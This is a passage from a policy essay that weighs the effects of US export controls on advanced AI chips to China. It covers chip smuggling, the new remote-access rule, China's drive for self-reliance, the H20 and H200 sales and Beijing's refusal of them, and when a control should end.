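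Others who have no record to defend also think China is short of compute. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that buying H200s would help Chinese companies make up for that shortage and train leading models in the short term. Estevez had already called compute one of China's "key constraints" in the January notice from Covington. These assessments support the claim that the controls made a difference, but they don't show how far Chinese models would have advanced without them.

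### Smuggled chips

Estevez accepts that Chinese companies smuggle chips. He told The Wire China that on the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the government was indicting people for smuggling the same type of chip. But he doubts that smuggling can supply enough chips, saying that "a little drip here, a little drip there" wouldn't break the wall.

Outside researchers are less confident. The research group Epoch AI notes that a late 2023 analysis by CNAS found relatively little chip smuggling but expected it to grow. In 2024 several newspapers found widespread evidence of smuggling. CNAS warned in a June 2025 report that smuggled chips might make up a much larger share of the computing power China acquired from then on, because Washington had just restricted the H20 and was investigating TSMC's work for Huawei. Huawei may no longer be getting chips from TSMC, but the Trump administration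 later let the H20 back into China, so the share may not have risen as much as CNAS feared.

Nobody has a reliable count, partly because BIS is small. Estevez put its enforcement staff at about 175 federal officers. His interviewer at The Wire China said that BIS had only two export enforcement officers in mainland China and one in Hong Kong. Estevez agreed that this wasn't enough, but he thought officers had to stop the chips before they reached China. He told CSIS that apart from money for a new office on communications technology, his budget had been essentially flat since 2010, while the number of licences had at least doubled. His computer system couldn't list the licences BIS had granted to a company on the Entity List, so his staff had to search by hand.

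Many of the chips never pass through the United States. A company can ship them legally from a factory in Asia to a buyer in a third country, who sends them to China. Borman said BIS still lacks complete information about what leaves those countries. Estevez's "little drip" was therefore probably no more than an informed guess, unless intelligence agencies gave him much better figures than his own bureau had.

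### Rented chips

Estevez considers remote access a greater risk than smuggling. The rules had covered Chinese companies' own data centres abroad since November 2023, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a Malaysian company, for example, could buy the same chips and rent remote access to them to a Chinese customer, who would get thousands of connected chips at once without having to hide them.

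In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such rentals under the export controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The Trump administration issued a rule that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

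*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the details. Since 19 November, sellers have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, on the measure BIS uses for single chips. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the limit. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with the same score, so the limit is a little over a third of that cluster.

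BIS counts data centres together if they are networked to work as one. A Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts of computing capacity from several unconnected data centres, though these would be much less useful for training one large model. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it feared buyers would pass them on. Some American-owned buyers are exempt from this requirement.

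The rule largely reflects Estevez's view of where the risk was. He was also right in June when he said the AI diffusion rule was still on the books, because BIS has only now formally rescinded most of it.

Enforcing the new limit will be harder than blocking a shipment. The Institute for Security and Technology had pointed out in February that controlling remote access means managing how companies build up and use compute over time. Someone has to keep checking who a data centre's customers are, who ultimately owns those customers and how much compute they use. BIS was struggling to keep track of the chips themselves, and several of its experienced staff had left since Trump took office.

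### Sullivan's case for keeping the lead

In his spring 2026 Foreign Affairs essay, Sullivan assumed that the controls had preserved an American advantage. He argued that advanced chips provide the computing power for a lasting lead in AI, and that AI would speed up progress in almost every other field of science and military power. Relaxing the controls therefore meant "voluntarily surrendering one of the most decisive advantages" that the United States and its allies had. He did not estimate how much the controls had slowed China.

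Most of the essay is about subjects other than the controls. Sullivan thinks Americans wrongly see the competition as a race to the next invention, while China concentrates on production, scale and control of the materials that other countries need. He wants to return federal research funding to the high levels of the 1960s, attract more foreign engineers and rebuild American manufacturing. Raimondo made a similar argument when she called holding China back a fool's errand, though Sullivan supports the controls much more strongly.

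He also writes that the contest "has no end date", but Estevez says the controls will lose their force once China can make equally good chips. If both are right, a few years' delay is valuable mainly for what the United States does with the time. Chhabra, by contrast, expects AI to gain transformative abilities within about three years, so in his view even a temporary lead could cover the period that matters most.

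Either way, the United States would have to use its lead. McGuire gives a made-up example in which America is a year ahead in AI but its military takes a year to adopt each advance, while China's adopts it at once. He says the result is a tie. Sullivan had the same worry in office. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the United States led in building AI but was "behind the curve" in using it for national security. The obstacles he described inside the Pentagon were cultural and bureaucratic, so export controls can't remove them.

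## Whether the controls drove Chinese self-reliance

### A protected market

Before October 2022, Chinese companies could buy the best AI chips, nearly all of which came from Nvidia. Chinese chipmakers had slower chips and few customers, so they earned little money to develop better ones. The controls removed Nvidia's best products from the Chinese market. Critics say this gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers customers they could not otherwise have won, and cost American firms money they would have spent on research.

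Nvidia makes the argument most bluntly. A spokesperson told The Wire China in 2025 that the Biden controls had "enriched Huawei, without a single benefit in return". In April 2026 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, described conceding the Chinese market as "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Some independent analysts agree with Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in selling chips, about the controls' effect on Chinese buyers. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* attributes a major shift toward domestic chips to the controls. It reports that since the controls began, Chinese companies have bought more chips made in China, and sales of foreign chips there have declined.

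However, CSIS found that the shift was clearest in older, ordinary chips, which the controls were never meant to stop. China's capacity to make those chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and the first eight years of that growth came before the controls.

The controls may still have influenced purchases they didn't cover. An investor at a state-owned Chinese fund said that even companies outside the controls needed to consider domestic or non-American equipment in case of later sanctions, according to the Chinese news site Sixth Tone. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that a company can't safely build a billion-dollar business around chips the next administration might ban, so it invests in ones it can control.

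In February 2025, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that his worries about making advanced chips in China had eased. He said he was leading more than 2,000 companies in a drive for over 70 percent self-sufficiency, according to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*. But the first Trump administration had cut Huawei off by 2020, so the October 2022 controls can't be the only reason for his campaign.

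### Lost sales and research

The argument about research money is weaker. The Wire China reported that Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, while China's share of the company's revenue fell from 21 percent to 13 percent because sales elsewhere grew faster.

*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimates that American firms could lose about $77 billion of chip sales in the first year of a complete break with China. That would be a far larger disruption than the controls. Mainland Chinese firms gain only about $9 billion of sales in the report's model, less than half of what South Korean firms gain. Most of the lost business goes to foreign suppliers outside mainland China, at least in the first year.

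CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* tested the argument that the controls harmed innovation, using data from 30 large chip companies. It used earnings calls to sort the companies into those affected by the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, those affected by the October 2022 controls and those affected by neither. It then compared the groups' research spending and patents and found no substantial evidence of harm.

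Sullivan gives a simpler answer in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, recalling that Nvidia warned in 2022 that the controls would cost it a lot of money. Nvidia was worth less than $400 billion then and several trillion three years later. This shows that it could afford to lose Chinese sales during a boom. It might have been richer still with them, but a shortage of cash is unlikely to have held back its research.

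### Made in China 2025

Estevez begins his reply to the self-reliance criticism by pointing to Made in China 2025, Beijing's 2015 plan to build up advanced industries, including chips. "I believe President Xi," he told CSIS in January 2025. If China had already decided to make its own chips, the controls didn't cause that decision.

He and his interviewer, Gregory Allen, then discussed how China built a powerful electric car industry even though the United States had no export controls on electric cars. Sullivan makes the same point about Tesla. He told The Verge that Elon Musk thought a foothold in China would help the company, but that foreign firms there repeatedly lose out to local rivals through technology transfer, theft or "just brutal competition". He expects the same to happen with AI chips.

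The officials believe that selling chips to China doesn't prevent self-reliance, and that withholding them at least makes it harder to achieve. Estevez said BIS had put 120 Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List to deny them parts for the foreign machines they were copying. He also said he would rather China spent its money on a chip industry than on missile seekers.

His account has become a little more absolute. In January 2025 he said the drive for self-reliance had "nothing to do with export controls", but acknowledged that the controls probably irked Beijing and reminded it that it was lucky to have started. In June 2026 he dropped that qualification, telling The Wire China that China would have made a "blinding effort" regardless and that nothing his team did would have changed its course. Yet in the same interview he said China would "pour money into trying to get around those controls",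 so at least some of that spending must be a response to them.

The 2015 plan is good evidence of Beijing's aim, but much weaker evidence of the speed of the effort or of what private companies would have bought. Seven years after Beijing published it, Chinese AI companies were still buying almost all their chips from Nvidia, and the controls left them less choice about switching.

China's success with electric cars shows that it can take over an industry without American controls to provoke it. But it doesn't show how soon China would have done so in chips, because advanced chipmakers need machines that only one company in the world can build, and carmakers don't.

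Other people involved in the policy have taken the risk more seriously than Estevez. WIRED reports that experts thought the controls might encourage companies around the world to build an "America-free supply chain". Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official under Biden who worked on the AI diffusion rule, told The Wire China that tighter restrictions create "potential market vacuums" for Chinese companies to fill.

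### Patents and purchases

Several studies have tried to measure how American restrictions affect Chinese innovation, with different results. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in fields affected by the "small yard, high fence" policy with those in other fields, before and after the policy. American applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in the affected fields relative to the others. Chinese applicants' filings at home did not fall significantly, but Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps because a shrinking American market gave them less reason to innovate.

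*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study, found that Chinese companies collaborated less with American inventors and produced fewer patents after being added to the Entity List. The whole decline in patents came from companies that had previously worked with Americans, and the more innovative companies suffered less. This suggests that losing American partners hurts Chinese companies, at least those Washington targets directly.

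Other researchers have found the opposite. *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes a study of controls on technology with both civilian and military uses between 2007 and 2019, which found that the controls led Chinese manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations". Blanding and Wen (2026), in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China’s Innovation Surge*, likewise warn that restrictions can cause the breakthroughs they are meant to prevent.

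These results needn't contradict each other, because a company that loses its American partners may invent less while its local competitors and suppliers gain customers and invent more. But the studies of older restrictions cover different goods and often single companies, so they are an uncertain guide to rules that cut a whole country off from the best chips.

Studies of the October 2022 controls that compare AI hardware with other fields also mix the effect of the controls with that of the AI boom, because ChatGPT came out weeks after the first rules and sharply increased demand for AI chips. The effect of government spending is just as hard to separate out. China announced a $47.5 billion chip fund in May 2024, its third round of state investment in a decade, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. The earlier rounds support Estevez's argument, but they don't show how large the third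 would have been without the controls.

Purchasing figures are also difficult to interpret. *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, from the South Korean research institute KIEP, found a 32.5 percent decline in China's imports of chipmaking equipment, though Dutch exports to China rose. The decline was greatest in regions with advanced factories and foreign plant owners such as Samsung. It therefore partly reflects foreign companies buying less for their Chinese plants, and is weak evidence that Chinese firms had switched to local machines.

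None of this work estimates whether the controls will lead China to make chips as good as Nvidia's sooner, or by how many years. Estevez may be right that they won't, but the evidence he gives doesn't establish it.

### Selling the H20 and the H200

The second Trump administration partly reversed the policy. It restricted the H20 in 2025, then agreed that August to let Nvidia sell it to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, with the government taking 25 percent. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications case by case, under added security conditions, instead of presuming it would refuse them.

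The administration argued partly that keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips would preserve American firms' income and leave Huawei with fewer customers. In 2020, Saif Khan had also wanted to keep China dependent, but by denying it the machines to make its own chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, mocked the Biden rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export. Trump called the H20 "obsolete", and one of his officials told The Wire China that the administration had at least begun requiring licences for a chip that Biden had left uncontrolled.

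Buchanan called the H20 decision "a unilateral surrender" in WIRED. Sullivan told The Wire China that the H200 belonged "inside the yard", and told The Verge that selling it was "a gift to China" because chips were the country's main constraint. He added that Tencent and Alibaba could use American chips in data centres abroad to sell Chinese models to the rest of the world, defeating the administration's aim of having the world run on American technology.

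Estevez said he would not have allowed the sale of the H200 because it was "multiples better than the line that we had drawn". He called the argument that chip sales keep China dependent on American technology "specious". In his view, China learns a technology, undercuts its competitors and then takes over the market, so it would buy American chips only until it could replace them. He also said that American chips running a Chinese model amount to "a Chinese stack". That remark is less convincing, because Washington could still cut off the chips whatever model ran on them.

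Sullivan had not prepared for this reversal. In 2022 he assembled officials from several agencies in the Situation Room to work through how an AI race with China might go, including trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI. The results are classified, but he told The Verge that every scenario assumed the export controls would continue. He said this may have been "a failure of imagination". He had expected the second Trump administration to keep the controls because the first had pioneered such restrictions.

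Estevez told The Wire China that when he and his colleagues met at Stanford after leaving office, they thought loosening the controls was one of the greatest risks.

### What China bought

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, according to a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

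In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who now runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing let in the first ones in August, case by case. The US reportedly allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

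By early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld import approval, even though Chinese technology companies wanted them. The figure comes from two unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned that month, and on 17 November his interim successor, Colette Kress, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping US-licensed AI chips to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation there in the previous quarter, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress didn't explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions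 are in place". The American government was still willing to license the H200, but Beijing had kept most of the supply out.

China could have had hundreds of thousands of better chips but turned most of them down, which is the best evidence so far for the officials' view of Beijing's aims. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry, according to Technopolis News. If China won't let the chips in, Washington can hardly use them to keep it dependent.

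But Beijing refused the chips after three years of controls. It had let Chinese companies buy freely from Nvidia until 2022, and it may have become stricter because the United States had shown it could cut them off. The US reversal might not have reassured Beijing, since Washington could change its policy again. So the refusal weakens the case for selling chips now to keep China dependent, but it doesn't show that the controls played no part in ending that dependence.

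Chinese companies also still rely on American hardware. Technopolis News reported that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. Some of that training may have taken place in data centres abroad. If so, Beijing has been reserving its home market for Chinese chipmakers while its AI companies use better chips elsewhere. The new American rule on remote access makes it harder to use chips abroad, and could give those companies another reason to buy from Huawei.

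### When a control should end

Estevez told The Wire China that the controls "are good until the Chinese can produce something as good", after which there is no point in having them. He thought China was still behind, so by that rule it was too early to release the H200.

The rule is hard to apply because China might design a chip as good as Nvidia's but be unable to make many of them. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. If the purpose is to limit China's total compute, a control could still be useful after a Chinese chip matches the American one. Nvidia also keeps improving its products, so BIS might lift controls on an old chip while restricting its successor.

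Estevez accepts that a president might give up some controls earlier as part of a larger deal with China, much as governments give up weapons in arms control agreements. Sullivan told The Wire China that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation".

Estevez's rule also makes the self-reliance criticism more important than he allows. If a control lasts only until China catches up, anything that helps China catch up sooner shortens the control's useful life. Suppose, with invented dates, that China would match Nvidia in 2036 without controls and in 2032 with them. With controls, China would have worse chips for the ten years to 2032, then match Nvidia four years earlier than it otherwise would have. Someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2030, as Chhabra roughly does, should accept that trade, but someone more worried about which country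 supplies the world's chips in 2040 might not, even if they agree on everything the controls have done so far.
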